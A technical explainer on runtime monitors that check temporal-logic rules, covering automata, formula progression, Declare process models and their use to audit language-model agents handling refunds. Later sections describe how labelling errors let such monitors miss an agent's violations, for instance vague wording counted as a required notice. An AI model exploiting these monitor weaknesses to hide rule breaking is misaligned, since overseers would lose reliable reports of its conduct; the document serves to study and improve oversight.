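The automaton so far shows only whether the run would satisfy the rules if it ended now. To find out whether that could change, software checks which states are still reachable. Winkler and colleagues give the rule for each state:

- An accepting state is permanently satisfied if every state reachable from it is accepting, and currently satisfied otherwise.
- A rejecting state is permanently violated if no accepting state is reachable from it, and currently violated otherwise.

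Waiting and Clear are currently satisfied, because the agent can reach Owed from either. Owed is currently violated, because a notice leads back to Clear. Failed is permanently violated. The software labels the states once, before any run. During a run, the monitor only has to look up the next state and its label.

| After step | Trace A | State | Verdict | Trace B | State | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
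| 0 | nothing | Waiting | currently satisfied | nothing | Waiting | currently satisfied |
| 1 | verified | Clear | currently satisfied | refund | Failed | permanently violated |
| 2 | refund | Owed | currently violated | verified | Failed | permanently violated |
| 3 | nothing | Owed | currently violated | | | |
| 4 | notified | Clear | currently satisfied | | | |

The table no longer shows that R1 is permanently satisfied from step 1 of trace A, because the label describes the two rules together. To report on each rule as well, the software would have to store a separate label for each rule in every state.

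Process-mining researchers were marking automata in this way in 2011, under the name "coloured automata", but they had not proved that the colours were right. De Giacomo and colleagues did. For any formula, they write four more formulas, one per verdict, each true on exactly the traces after which that verdict applies. These formulas require LDLf, which extends LTLf with regular expressions. De Giacomo and colleagues then show that a single automaton can report all four verdicts.

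For infinite traces, Bauer and colleagues start from two Büchi automata, one for the formula and one for its negation. The LTL3 verdict becomes false when the first automaton can no longer accept any continuation of the trace observed so far, and true when the second can't.

### Rewriting the formula after each step

Progression needs no automaton. The function prog takes a formula and the set of propositions true at the current step, and returns the formula that the rest of the trace must satisfy. The rules, which go back to Bacchus and Kabanza's work on automated planning, are the expansion laws with the current step filled in:

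- prog(p) = true if p is true at this step, and false otherwise
- prog(not φ) = not prog(φ)
- prog(φ and ψ) = prog(φ) and prog(ψ), and likewise for "or"
- prog(X φ) = φ
- prog(F φ) = prog(φ) or F φ
- prog(G φ) = prog(φ) and G φ
- prog(φ U ψ) = prog(ψ) or (prog(φ) and (φ U ψ))
- prog(φ W ψ) = prog(ψ) or (prog(φ) and (φ W ψ))

For release, the rule is prog(φ release ψ) = prog(ψ) and (prog(φ) or (φ release ψ)). Winkler and colleagues print this rule with φ and ψ swapped, which would turn every formula of the form G p into "false", but their worked examples use the correct version.

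At step 2 of trace A, the agent pays a refund. The implication inside R2 is "(not refund) or F notified". Its first half becomes false, and its second half becomes "false or F notified", which simplifies to F notified. The rule for G adds R2 itself, so the monitor carries forward "F notified and R2". The table gives the simplified result after every step.

| After step | Trace A | Rest of R1 | Rest of R2 | Trace B | Rest of R1 | Rest of R2 |
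|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | R1 | R2 | nothing | R1 | R2 |
| 1 | verified | true | R2 | refund | **false** | F notified and R2 |
| 2 | refund | true | **F notified and R2** | verified | false | F notified and R2 |
| 3 | nothing | true | **F notified and R2** | | | |
| 4 | notified | true | R2 | | | |

When the two remainders are joined by "and", only four formulas can appear: "R1 and R2" (Waiting), "R2" (Clear), "F notified and R2" (Owed) and "false" (Failed). In general, if the software simplifies the formulas suitably, each formula that progression can produce corresponds to a state of the automaton. Building the automaton requires computing all of these formulas in advance, whereas progression computes only those that the run reaches.

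#### If the run ended here

These rules assume that another step follows. To get a provisional verdict, Winkler and colleagues progress the formula a second time as if the current step were the last. The LTLf conditions for a last step then reduce the formula to true or false. At step 2 of trace A, R2 reduces to false because that step contains no notice.

In *EAGLE can do Efficient LTL Monitoring*, Barringer, Goldberg and colleagues evaluate the formula that is left over when the trace ends. In their example, y must eventually become positive whenever x is positive, which has the same form as R2. If x has been positive and the trace ends before y becomes positive, the leftover "eventually" counts as false and the leftover "always" as true. A leftover "until" counts as false and a leftover "weak until" as true.

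EAGLE's general language also lets users define their own operators by recursion. No LTL formula expresses the rule that p must be true at every even step, but users can define it in EAGLE as Even(p) = p and X X Even(p). Definitions can also store data, so a refund for order 17 could create the requirement "eventually a notice for order 17".

### Verdicts that rewriting alone misses

If progression returns "false", no continuation can satisfy the formula. The converse does not hold. In the earlier example where the agent hands over to a human while a notice is still owed, and may send none after the handover, the remaining formula contains both:

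F notified and G(not notified)

No trace satisfies this, but the rewriting rules treat the two parts separately and don't check them against each other. After an empty step, the rules return the same pair. A monitor that waits for the formula to become "false" would therefore report "undecided" for as long as the agent sends nothing, and would report the violation only if a notice arrived.

Progression can also fail to show that a formula is certain to be satisfied. For example, "F notified or G(not notified)" is true on every trace, but progressing it through an empty step gives back the same formula instead of "true".

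The remedy is a satisfiability check, in which a solver determines whether any trace at all satisfies a given formula. Winkler and colleagues combine it with the two progressions. Let φ be what remains if the run continues:

- If the run would satisfy the rule by ending now, the solver checks "not φ". The verdict is currently satisfied if some trace satisfies "not φ", and permanently satisfied otherwise.
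- If the run would violate the rule by ending now, the solver checks φ. The verdict is currently violated if some trace satisfies φ, and permanently violated otherwise.

In the handover example, the solver finds no trace that satisfies the remainder, so the monitor immediately reports a permanent violation. At step 2 of trace A, the solver finds that a notice at the next step would satisfy "F notified and R2", so the violation is current but not permanent.

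On finite traces, a run that violates a safety rule can never satisfy it later, so the verdict "currently violated" never occurs and the monitor can skip the solver check for it. R1 is a safety rule, and so is R3 with weak next. R3 with strong next is not, because a later notice can still satisfy it.

TRAC, the monitor that Alamdari and colleagues built for language-model agents, uses progression without a satisfiability check. They acknowledge that it can therefore report a rule as undecided when the outcome is already certain, but cite Bauer and Falcone's view that such cases rarely arise in real specifications. That view is plausible for single rules written from a catalogue, but less convincing for a long list of rules written by different people, since the conflict above arises from two rules that each make sense alone. To detect such conflicts, a satisfiability check would have to cover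 all the rules together, whereas TRAC can progress each one separately.

### Constant memory for rules about the past

Rules that refer only to the past can be monitored with a short piece of code, without an automaton or a solver. In *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* (2002), Havelund and Roşu presented a program that generates this code from a past-time formula. They developed it at NASA's Ames Research Center for testing software. The translation works because the value of a past operator depends only on the current step and on its own value one step earlier.

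In the past-time form of R1, G(refund → once verified), the monitor evaluates the part inside the G at every step. It needs two assignments:

- once verified = verified now, or "once verified" was true at the previous step
- R1 respected = no refund now, or "once verified" is true

On trace A, "once verified" becomes true at step 1 and stays true, so the refund at step 2 is allowed. On trace B, "once verified" is still false when the refund comes at step 1, so the monitor reports a violation.

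The generated code does this for any past-time formula by keeping two rows of bits, one for the previous step and one for the current step, with one bit per subformula in each row. At each step, the code fills in the current row from the smallest subformulas up to the whole formula, reports a violation if the last bit is 0, and copies the current row over the previous one. The formula "refund → once verified" has four subformulas, counting itself, so the two rows take eight bits regardless of the trace's length. The running time is proportional to the length of the trace times the size of the formula.

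R2 is not a safety property, so no formula of the form G(past formula) can express it. The algorithm can still keep track of whether a notice is owed. Havelund and Roşu include an interval operator, and [refund, notified) is true if there has been a refund and no notice has come at that step or since. The assignment is:

- owed = (refund now, or "owed" was true at the previous step) and no notice now

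This bit is 1 exactly when R2 is currently violated, so in trace A it is 1 after steps 2 and 3 and 0 after step 4. It doesn't give permanent verdicts, but this doesn't matter for R2, which never reaches one.

### Costs before and during the run

In the worst case, the number of states in the automaton is doubly exponential in the size of the formula, because the nondeterministic automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula and making it deterministic can add another exponential. The second increase occurs, for example, with a rule that a refund must occur exactly ten steps before the last step of the run. A nondeterministic automaton can guess which refund is the right one and count the remaining steps, which takes 12 states. A deterministic one has to record whether there was a refund at each of the last eleven steps, which takes 2¹¹ = 2,048 states. Once the automaton is in memory,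 each step of monitoring takes little computation.

Progression needs no preparation. Each rewriting takes time proportional to the formula's length but can double that length, so the formula can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The solver's task is PSPACE-complete and gets harder as the formula grows. Simplification prevents much of this growth. For example, a second refund before any notice turns "F notified and R2" into "F notified and F notified and R2", and deleting the duplicate restores the earlier formula. With suitable simplification, only finitely many different formulas can arise, although the bound on their number is again doubly exponential. Formulas must therefore repeat in a long enough run, so the monitor can store the solver's answers and reuse them.

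### How the methods compare in practice

In September 2026, Winkler and colleagues compared the methods on two sets of problems, each problem with one formula and one trace. They ran the automata-based monitor with two programs that build automata, Lydia and Spot. Their progression monitor used the satisfiability solver BLACK. A combined monitor started with progression while building the automaton in parallel, and switched to the automaton when it was ready. Each method had 180 seconds per problem on a computer with a ten-core laptop processor. All methods gave the same verdicts.

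The process-mining set came from published event logs, which record the steps of real business processes. For each log, software extracted Declare-style rules, joined them into one formula, and tested the formula on up to 100 of the log's traces. This gave 3,637 problems with an average trace length of 18 steps.

| Monitor | Solved, of 3,637 | Share | Average time | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
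| Automaton, built by Lydia | 2,621 | 72% | 0.80 s | 0.09 s |
| Automaton, built by Spot | 2,621 | 72% | 2.11 s | 0.01 s |
| Progression | 3,535 | 97% | 2.71 s | 0.19 s |
| Combined, with Spot | 3,577 | 98% | 4.42 s | 0.11 s |

The times cover only the problems each monitor solved, so the higher averages for progression and the combined monitor partly reflect harder problems.

The other set used 1,744 formulas from a 2025 competition for tools that generate programs from temporal specifications. Each formula had up to three traces of 500 steps, which gave 4,471 problems in total. Progression solved 3,710 of them (83%). Progression and the Lydia monitor both solved 2,744 problems, progression alone solved 966, and the Lydia monitor alone solved at least 750. The combination does well because the two methods succeed on rather different problems. Over both sets, progression solved 18% more problems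 than the automata-based monitor, and the combined monitor solved about 30% more.

When the automata-based monitor ran out of time, it was almost always while building the automaton, and construction took more than 90% of its time overall. Progression was clearly better on formulas of size above about 1,000 or with more than about 80 propositions. Whenever progression ran out of time on a problem that the automaton solved, the final verdict was permanent. Winkler and colleagues suggest that this is because the solver then has to prove that no suitable trace exists, which is harder than finding one. Repeated formulas and early permanent verdicts kept the number of checks low, at an average of 61 for a trace of 500 steps.

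The 72% and 97% from the process-mining comparison are limited evidence about monitoring an AI agent. The set has at most 100 traces per formula, so the 1,016 problems on which the automata-based monitor failed may come from as few as eleven formulas. The time limit also applied to each trace separately, whereas a company would build the automaton once and use it for every conversation. A construction that takes ten minutes counted as a failure, but would be acceptable for rules that stay in force for a year. Where both methods finished, the automaton was about twice as fast on average, even including construction time.

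### Rules with arithmetic

*Monitoring Arithmetic Temporal Properties on Finite Traces* (2022) extends LTLf with linear arithmetic, so a formula can compare variables within one step or between neighbouring steps. If the trace records the running totals *refunded* and *paid*, the rule that refunds never exceed the customer's payments is G(refunded ≤ paid).

An automaton treats each numerical comparison as an unrelated proposition, so it can miss contradictions between them. In the earlier example, x must rise at every step and must equal 2 at some step. After the values 0 and 3, x can no longer equal 2, but the automaton still has a path to an accepting state through a step where "x = 2" is true. The 2022 method therefore adds a graph of the values that the variables can still take. This graph can be infinite, in which case the construction never finishes.

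Progression substitutes the observed values into the formula. With x′ for the value of x at the next step, the rule is:

G(x′ > x) and F(x = 2)

After the value 0, the formula becomes "x > 0 and G(x′ > x) and F(x = 2)", which the solver can satisfy. After the value 3, the first part becomes x > 3, and the solver finds that no sequence of later values can satisfy the whole formula, so the monitor correctly reports a permanent violation.

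Monitoring arithmetic rules is undecidable in general, so no method can succeed on all of them. Both methods always finish on some classes of rule, including those that only compare rational-valued variables with one another or with constants, such as G(refunded ≤ paid). The automata-based method also finishes on rules with "bounded lookback", which roughly means that values depend on each other across only a limited number of steps. Nobody has shown this for progression. For some safety rules, and some rules that a finite run can permanently satisfy, only progression is guaranteed to finish.

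Winkler and colleagues found no standard collection of arithmetic problems, so they gathered 36 from the examples of three existing tools. Progression solved 32, their automata-based monitor solved 19, and *ada*, an older automata-based program written in Python, solved 10. Progression solved every problem that either automata-based monitor solved. On the problems that both progression and the newer automata-based monitor solved, progression took 28% of the time on average. The 36 problems are 18 problems each run once with integers and once with real numbers, and several differ only in a size parameter. Even so, progression's advantage is larger and more consistent than it was without arithmetic. The newer automata-based monitor spent more than 99% of its time on preparation, most of which a single trace never uses.

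### Choosing between them

For R1 and R2 alone, the automaton is the obvious choice because it has four states, a person can check it by hand, and every conversation can use the same copy. An automaton also suits most short lists of fixed rules. The past-time algorithm suits safety rules on systems that produce events very quickly or have little memory. Progression is better for formulas with hundreds of parts, for arithmetic, and for audits that apply a formula to only a few logs. If the size of the automaton is hard to predict, the combined monitor removes the need to choose in advance.

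Progression also makes it easier to change the rules while the agent is running. Alamdari and colleagues point out that the monitor can add a new rule to its current formulas without any construction step, and can drop an old rule just as easily. A company that uses automata can get much the same benefit by running a separate small automaton for each rule, but if it combines the rules into one automaton, it has to rebuild that automaton when they change. Under either method, a monitor for a rule added partway through a run has no record of the earlier steps, so the software should first replay the log from the beginning through the new rule.

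The methods differ most in how well they explain a violation. If one automaton covers forty rules, the state Failed does not show which of them the agent broke. Progression can keep the rules separate and give a verdict on each, and the remaining formula, such as "F notified and R2", shows what the agent still has to do. TRAC also stores a witness, a list of the steps at which the formula changed, with the input, output and propositions at each. For R1 on trace B, the witness has one entry, the refund at step 1. For R2 on trace A, it has two, the refund that created the obligation and the notice that discharged it. In a conversation of several hundred steps, an auditor could go straight to those entries and check the propositions against what the agent did.

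## Monitoring business processes

Researchers in business process management, the study of how organisations coordinate work towards a goal, used temporal logic long before anyone applied it to language-model agents. The field's event logs already suited the logic. In the log of a company's order system, for example, each entry names a task, such as "approve payment", and the case it belongs to, so the task names can serve directly as propositions. Each case is expected to end after an unknown number of steps, which makes LTLf a natural choice.

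Another reason was that a flowchart has to show every permitted path, while many business rules exclude only a few. *Monitoring Business Constraints with Linear Temporal Logic* (Maggi, Montali and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of two tasks that must not both occur in one case. To draw this as a flowchart, the designer has to insert a choice between the tasks and decide who makes it, when, and how many times. The rule doesn't specify any of this, so the flowchart ends up either complicated or too strict.

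Maggi and colleagues also explained why checking the design of a process is not enough. Customers and partner firms act as they like, and a hospital specialist may break a rule to save a life. They therefore wanted a monitor that reports violations as they happen. It also had to keep working afterwards, because a violation in a business process is not always misconduct and seldom ends the case.

### Declare

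Declare is a language and software system for describing a process as a set of constraints instead of a flowchart. Any run that satisfies all the constraints is allowed, a principle that Pešić, Bošnački and van der Aalst described for DecSerFlow, a related language for web services. A Declare model with no constraints allows every run, and each added constraint rules some out.

Users draw constraints as labelled arrows between tasks, and software uses a template to translate each arrow into LTLf. R1 is an instance of the precedence template, and R2 is an instance of the response template. The table gives five other templates.

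| Template | Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Absence 2 | a occurs at most once | not F(a and X F a) |
| Responded existence | if a occurs, b occurs too, before or after it | F a → F b |
| Alternate response | after each a, b occurs before a occurs again | G(a → X((not a) U b)) |
| Not coexistence | a and b do not both occur | not(F a and F b) |
| Not succession | b never occurs after a | G(a → not F b) |

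De Giacomo and colleagues use a ticket-booking process as their example. A customer may pay at most once, must get a ticket after that, and cannot get one before paying. A customer who pays must also accept the booking conditions at some point, and nobody may both get a ticket and cancel. The runs "pay, accept, get ticket" and "accept, pay, get ticket" both comply, and so does a run in which nothing happens.

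A template can still be written down incorrectly. For "no ticket before payment", De Giacomo and colleagues print the formula ((not get) U pay) or not F pay. A customer who takes a ticket and never pays satisfies this formula. The second half should be "not F get", which makes the whole formula equivalent to the weak until of R1.

### One automaton for all the rules

A manager who monitors a Declare model wants to know the status of each rule and whether the rules can still be satisfied together. Maggi and colleagues answer both with one automaton. They build a small automaton for each rule, combine them, and colour every combined state with the status of each rule.

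Suppose the company adds a rule to R2:

- R4: no notices once the customer's account is closed, or G(closed → G(not notified)).

The coloured automaton for R2 and R4 has six states.

| State | R2 | R4 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notice owed, account open (the start) | currently satisfied | currently satisfied | currently satisfied |
| Notice owed, account open | currently violated | currently satisfied | currently violated |
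| No notice owed, account closed | currently satisfied | currently satisfied | currently satisfied |
| Notice owed, account closed | currently violated | currently satisfied | **permanently violated** |
| No notice owed, forbidden notice sent | currently satisfied | permanently violated | permanently violated |
| Notice owed, forbidden notice sent | currently violated | permanently violated | permanently violated |

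If the agent pays a refund and someone then closes the account, the run reaches the fourth row. Neither R2 nor R4 is permanently violated on its own, but R4 now forbids the notice that R2 requires, as in the earlier handover example. Separate monitors would not report a permanent violation until the notice went out or the case ended.

An ordinary automaton for "R2 and R4" would detect the conflict just as early, but it would merge the last three rows into a single failed state. Keeping the rows separate requires extra states, and the process-mining benchmark of Winkler and colleagues showed that the automaton for a long list of rules is hard to build even without them.

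Maggi, Westergaard and colleagues (2011), in *Runtime Verification of LTL-Based Declarative Process Models*, added a fifth verdict, "conflict", to the usual four. A set of rules is in conflict after a trace if:

- no rule in the set is permanently violated on its own;
- the rules in the set can no longer all be satisfied;
- removing any one of them would make the rest satisfiable again.

The last condition excludes rules that play no part in the conflict. After the refund and the closure, the conflicting set is R2 and R4, even if the company is also monitoring R1 and thirty other rules. The software also computes recovery sets, which are the smallest possible sets of rules whose removal resolves the conflict. Here there are two, R2 alone and R4 alone. The number of conflicting sets can grow exponentially with the number of rules. Maggi and colleagues encountered only small cases in their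 first experiments and left large real models for later work.

The combined automaton can also help prevent violations. In the second row, closing the account leads to a state from which the rules can no longer all be satisfied. De Giacomo and colleagues point out that the monitor can at any moment list every task that would lead to such a state, so a clerk could see that the account must stay open until the customer has received the notice.

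### Carrying on after a violation

Once a rule is permanently violated, its automaton can report nothing new. Maggi and colleagues implemented three ways of continuing:

- Ignore: the monitor leaves the rule violated and follows only the others.
- Reset: the monitor returns the rule to its initial state, as if the case had just begun.
- Skip: the monitor returns the rule to its state just before the violation, as if the offending event had not occurred.

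They can give different results on the same trace. One example involves the stricter rule that each refund needs its own notice before the next refund, which is called an alternate response.

| Step | Event | Ignore | Reset | Skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | refund | notice owed | notice owed | notice owed |
| 1 | refund | **violation** | **violation**, then nothing owed | **violation**, then notice owed |
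| 2 | nothing | violated | nothing owed | notice owed |
| 3 | refund | violated | notice owed | **violation**, then notice owed |
| 4 | notified | violated | nothing owed | nothing owed |

The agent paid three refunds but sent only one notice, so two refunds had no notice of their own. Skipping is the only strategy that reports two violations. Resetting discards the pending obligation from step 0, so it does not report the refund at step 3 as a violation.

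The gap can be wider, as in the investment example of Maggi and colleagues, where an investor may not both buy bonds and receive a high yield. If she buys bonds and then receives a high yield three times, skipping reports three violations. Resetting, which TRAC uses, reports only one because it erases the bond purchase from the monitor's memory. Maggi and colleagues conclude that no strategy is best in general. An auditor should at least know which strategy produced a count, since an agent with one violation under resetting may have behaved no better than an agent with three under skipping.

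The company can also change the rules while cases are running, for example to resolve a conflict by dropping a recovery set, or because a new law has come into force. The software can update the existing automaton, which Maggi and colleagues report is much faster than building a new one. They suggest that frequent violations may also be a reason to remove a constraint. That is sensible for a rule of thumb about office work, but frequent violations of a rule like R1 would be a reason to change the agent.

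### Rules about the status of other rules

Recovery strategies determine what the monitor does after a violation. A company may also want to prescribe what the staff or the agent must do in response. De Giacomo and colleagues do this with metaconstraints, which are rules that refer to the verdict on another rule. LDLf can express each verdict as a formula, so the software can compile a metaconstraint into an automaton like any other rule.

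Compensation is the kind most useful for an AI agent. For instance, if R1 is permanently violated, a member of staff must review the payment. Logicians call this a contrary-to-duty obligation because it arises only when someone has violated another duty. The simplest formula is an implication from the violation to "a review occurs". De Giacomo and colleagues note that a review held before the violation would satisfy this formula, so they give a reactive version that requires the compensating rule to hold after the violation.

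The 2020 version of the reactive formula requires the compensating rule to hold from at least one point after the violation. This works for a review, which has to happen only once. It fails for a prohibition, such as "no more refunds in this case". A prohibition holds trivially once the run is over, so the formula would be true however many refunds followed. A prohibition needs the other LDLf operator, which requires the rule to hold from every point after the violation.

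A contextual metaconstraint applies a rule only while another rule has a certain verdict. For example, the company could forbid closing an account while R2 is currently violated. R2 and R4 would then conflict only if someone broke this new rule or the agent paid a refund after the closure.

Priority metaconstraints choose between rules that have come into conflict. In the booking process, a customer who pays and then cancels puts two rules at odds, since payment requires a ticket and cancellation excludes one. De Giacomo and colleagues give priority to the exclusion. They follow a run in which the customer pays, accepts the conditions, cancels, and then takes the ticket anyway:

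- The cancellation creates the conflict, and from then on the priority rule requires that no ticket be issued.
- Taking the ticket permanently violates the exclusion, and the priority rule with it.
- The same event activates a compensation rule that the ticket must be returned, which is currently violated until the customer does so.

A priority determines which of two conflicting rules to follow, but it doesn't remedy the violation of the other. The customer whose booking was cancelled has paid and has no ticket, and under the model the company doesn't have to refund them unless someone adds a rule requiring it.

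In the 2022 version, De Giacomo and colleagues built the method into RuM, a toolkit for Declare, and measured the time and memory needed to construct monitors for a real medical model. These measurements don't show whether the method's warnings would change what hospital staff do.

### Ships in one-week logs

Maggi and colleagues carried out a case study on maritime safety using real logs from Thales, an electronics company that works in defence and security. The data came from the Automatic Identification System, a transponder that broadcasts a ship's navigational state. Each vessel was a case, and each change of state was an event, such as *moored*, *at anchor* or *under way using engine*. Each type of vessel, including passenger ships, fishing boats, dredgers and tankers, had its own log, which was a one-week excerpt from a longer record.

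Software, rather than a person, found the rules by searching the logs for response and not-coexistence constraints that the recorded ships had respected. The plan was to monitor other ships against these rules. Because a week's excerpt may end mid-voyage, the software could also accept a response rule that some ships had not yet fulfilled when the excerpt ended.

Maggi and colleagues describe a model of dredger behaviour that links five navigational states through rules discovered by software. When a dredger drops anchor, several of these rules conflict, and removing any one of them resolves the conflict. Maggi and colleagues trace the conflict to the software, which checked each rule by itself and accepted some that were still unfulfilled. The monitor had therefore detected a fault in the rules rather than in the ship's behaviour.

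That is a useful result, since a company that derives rules for an AI agent from past conversations could make the same mistake. The study is weak evidence that monitoring improves safety. Maggi and colleagues give only part of their results, omit the number of vessels and events, and don't report whether any warning corresponded to dangerous or illegal conduct. Their leniency towards unfulfilled rules also needs a firm limit. No unfinished trace can permanently violate a response rule, so without a limit the software would accept every response rule, including "a ship that anchors must later sink".

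### Data, shared events and missing events

Basic Declare constraints refer only to task names, but many company controls depend on who performed a task or which item it involved. Under the four-eyes principle, for example, the person who approves a payment must not be the person who requested it. The rule "no payment before approval" is satisfied even when the same employee requests and approves the payment. With fifty employees, plain LTLf would need a hundred propositions, one for each employee requesting and one for each approving, and two more for each new employee.

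De Masellis and Su use first-order LTL to avoid needing a separate proposition for each employee. They treat each step as a snapshot of a database and extend the automata method so that a monitor can evaluate formulas about the stored values one snapshot at a time. Their approach has first-order LTL's usual problems with storage and undecidability.

Another difficulty arises when one event concerns several things. An event log normally assigns each event to one case, but a single notice may cover refunds for orders 17, 18 and 19. If the log has one trace per order, the notice must appear in all three, and anyone totalling the notices will count it three times. If the log has one trace per customer, R2 again fails to distinguish the orders. Neither choice is enough to check the rule that an account may be closed only after every order on it has been delivered or refunded. Checking this rule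 requires the account's trace, the traces of all its orders, and a record of which orders belong to it.

Logs can also lack events. A trace that breaks off early only leaves a response rule open, but one that starts late can make a precedence rule appear violated. If the agent verified the customer on Monday and the log begins on Tuesday, Tuesday's refund permanently violates R1, although nobody did anything wrong. The same happens if a clerk checks the customer's passport at a counter and doesn't record it. An auditor should give R1 no verdict in cases that were already open when the log excerpt begins.

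### Processes carried out partly by AI agents

Some of the developers of these methods now want to apply them to AI agents that take over tasks in a company. Eighteen researchers from universities and industry, including Montali and De Giacomo, set out a programme in a manifesto that grew out of a 2025 seminar. In *Agentic Business Process Management*, Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues (2026) propose that agents have "framed autonomy", which means that an agent may decide freely how to reach its goal within a set of rules and restrictions, called a frame.

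They distinguish a normative frame, which sets out what an agent must and must not do, from an operational one, which prescribes the steps. In their example, an agent must reject student assignments handed in late. An operational frame would make it look up the student, record the details in a database and send an email. A normative frame could replace all three instructions with a rule that the agent must not delete a rejected assignment before informing the student. In LTLf this is a precedence rule, (not deleted) W informed. It lets the agent send the email and record the details in either order.

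Calvanese and colleagues consider Declare as one of the languages for writing frames. They think it needs explicit notions of obligation, prohibition and permission, because people have mostly used it to shape how work proceeds and not to record who has which duties. A Declare model permits whatever it does not exclude, so it cannot mark an act as expressly permitted. Compensation metaconstraints already cover duties that follow a breach, which are part of what is missing.

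The manifesto also separates frames on individual agents from frames on the process as a whole. This matters for R1 if one agent verifies customers and another pays refunds. A monitor that reads only the paying agent's events never receives *verified* and will report every refund as a violation. It needs a shared log of both agents' events. Calvanese and colleagues leave open how a company should impose a frame, but mention a supervising agent, central orchestration and a shared memory as possibilities. They also list getting agents to use their frames as an unsolved problem.

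None of this has been tested yet. The manifesto is a position paper with no experiment, and Calvanese and colleagues call for empirical research to confirm or challenge their assumptions. They observe that the field lacks a comprehensive way to evaluate agents in business processes, and warn that a public benchmark could lose its value if models are trained on it. The closest experiment, Ferrando's on the agent for computer incidents, did not use a company's real cases or a Declare model.

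A Declare monitor could read part of such an agent's log unchanged. When the agent calls a payment tool, the log records a name, a time and a case number, much as it does when a clerk clicks a button. But if the agent makes a promise or gives a warning in a message, the log contains only the text, for which process mining has no ready-made task name.

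## Deciding which propositions an AI system's output makes true

A classical monitor can determine which propositions are true directly from events the program emits, such as "lock acquired". A monitor for an AI agent that handles refunds can read the agent's tool calls just as easily, but it must interpret the agent's sentences to determine whether the agent greeted the customer warmly or told them about the payment.

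Some propositions also depend on several turns. Suppose the agent asks for a date of birth and then a postcode, the customer gives both, and the agent replies, "Thanks, that all matches." No single message contains the verification, and the last message would mean something else if the agent had asked about a delivery address instead. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes the same difficulty with company policies, which may require the agent to get the user's explicit confirmation or read a record before it acts.

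### The labelling function

Alamdari and colleagues define a labelling function as a map

L : (I × O)⁺ → 2ᴾ

Here (I × O)⁺ is the set of non-empty sequences of input-output pairs, and 2ᴾ is the set of all subsets of P, the set of propositions. At step t, L takes the whole history and returns the propositions true at that step, so σₜ = L(i₁, o₁, …, iₜ, oₜ). The last pair is enough to label a tool call, but the identity check above also requires the earlier turns.

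The definition leaves open what each proposition means. *Notified* should be true only at a step where the agent tells the customer about a payment. A labeller that reads the whole history might also mark it true at every later step, as if it meant that the customer knows about a payment. If the agent then pays a second refund without telling the customer, *notified* is still true because of the old notice, and R2 is wrongly counted as satisfied. The same mistake with *verified* doesn't affect the result for R1, because the first verification already settles that rule.

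There are four common ways to build a labelling function.

| Method | What it reads | Typical mistake | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code hook | tool calls, their results, files and databases | misses whatever happens outside the recorded channels | engineering work for each tool |
| Trained classifier | text | misjudges wording unlike its training examples | labelled examples for each proposition |
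| Language model | text, plus a description of the proposition | misreads ambiguous wording or overlooks earlier turns | at least one model call per step |
| Human review | anything in the log | reviewers tire and disagree | too slow to stop most payments |

A language model is the most convenient choice for labelling text, because adding a proposition only requires writing a description of it. Alamdari and colleagues used a labelling prompt that gives the model a proposition and the text of an action. The model then checks whether the action uses the object, or performs the act, that the proposition names.

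### How a wrong label becomes a wrong verdict

The effect of a labelling error depends on the rule and on the direction of the error.

| Labelling error | Effect on R1 | Effect on R2 |
|---|---|---|
| misses a refund | hides a violation if the refund came too early | hides a violation if no notice follows |
| invents a refund | false violation if no verification has occurred | false violation if no notice follows |
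| misses a verification | false violation at the next refund | none |
| invents a verification | hides every later violation | none |
| misses a notice | none | false violation unless another notice follows |
| invents a notice | none | hides the violation for all earlier refunds |

Small error rates add up over a long run. Suppose a monitor checks G(not p) and the labeller wrongly marks p as true at 1% of steps, independently of its other errors. Over a 100-step conversation, the labeller avoids this error with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, so the chance of at least one false alarm is about 63%. If 100 of 10,000 such conversations contain a real violation and the monitor catches all of them, it also raises about 6,300 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are genuine. Reducing the chance of a false alarm to 5% per conversation would require an error rate of about one in 2,000 steps.

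Under R2, the same error rate makes the monitor miss violations instead. Suppose the agent pays a refund, never mentions it, and the conversation has 50 steps from the refund to the end. A single false *notified* label in those steps satisfies R2, and the chance of at least one is about 40%. The longer the agent leaves the customer uninformed, the more likely the monitor is to miss the violation. R3 is much less affected, because only three steps can supply the notice, and the chance that at least one of them has a false label is about 3%.

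Alamdari and colleagues prove that their monitor is sound, meaning that its final verdicts are correct, but the proof assumes perfect labels. Three propositions over 100 steps require 300 labels. If each label has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, all 300 are right in only about 5% of conversations. Most mistakes are harmless, such as wrongly labelling *verified* as true after it has already been true, but the proof doesn't cover traces that contain any mistakes. It does show that progression adds no errors, so a false "violated" or "satisfied" must come from a wrong label or a badly chosen formula. Alamdari and colleagues restart the monitor after a final verdict partly because labels can be wrong, although a false violation stays in the count.

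### Errors with a common cause

The 63% figure assumes independent errors. If the errors instead all fell in one conversation out of 100, with every step of it labelled wrongly, the labeller's average error rate would still be 1%, but only 1% of conversations would produce a false alarm. For this rule, clustered errors leave fewer conversations to investigate.

Clustered errors are much more dangerous when they coincide with violations. Suppose the agent ends some refund conversations with "You'll hear from us soon" instead of a notice, and the labeller labels this as a notice. The mistake may affect only one step in a thousand, but it hides every violation of R2 in those conversations. A company that tests its labeller on randomly chosen steps would probably not find the problem. It should also test on conversations that contain a refund, and measure missed and invented propositions separately.

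### Measured accuracy

Alamdari and colleagues compared labels from six language models with labels that code computed from the true state of three simulated environments. The environments were IPC-Trucks, a delivery-planning problem; TextWorld, a text-based cooking game; and ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of elementary science experiments.

| Model | IPC-Trucks | TextWorld | ScienceWorld |
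|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Alamdari and colleagues call the models highly effective labellers, and the labels were good enough for their monitor to beat language models that judged the logs directly. That description fits the two games better than IPC-Trucks, where more than a fifth of the labels were wrong. The smallest model did almost as well there as the largest, so a lack of ability probably doesn't explain the errors. They may occur because some rules concern the state of the truck, such as whether a loading area is free, which depends on earlier actions, while the labelling prompt covers only the current one. If so, a newer model would make the same mistakes unless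 it was also given the earlier actions.

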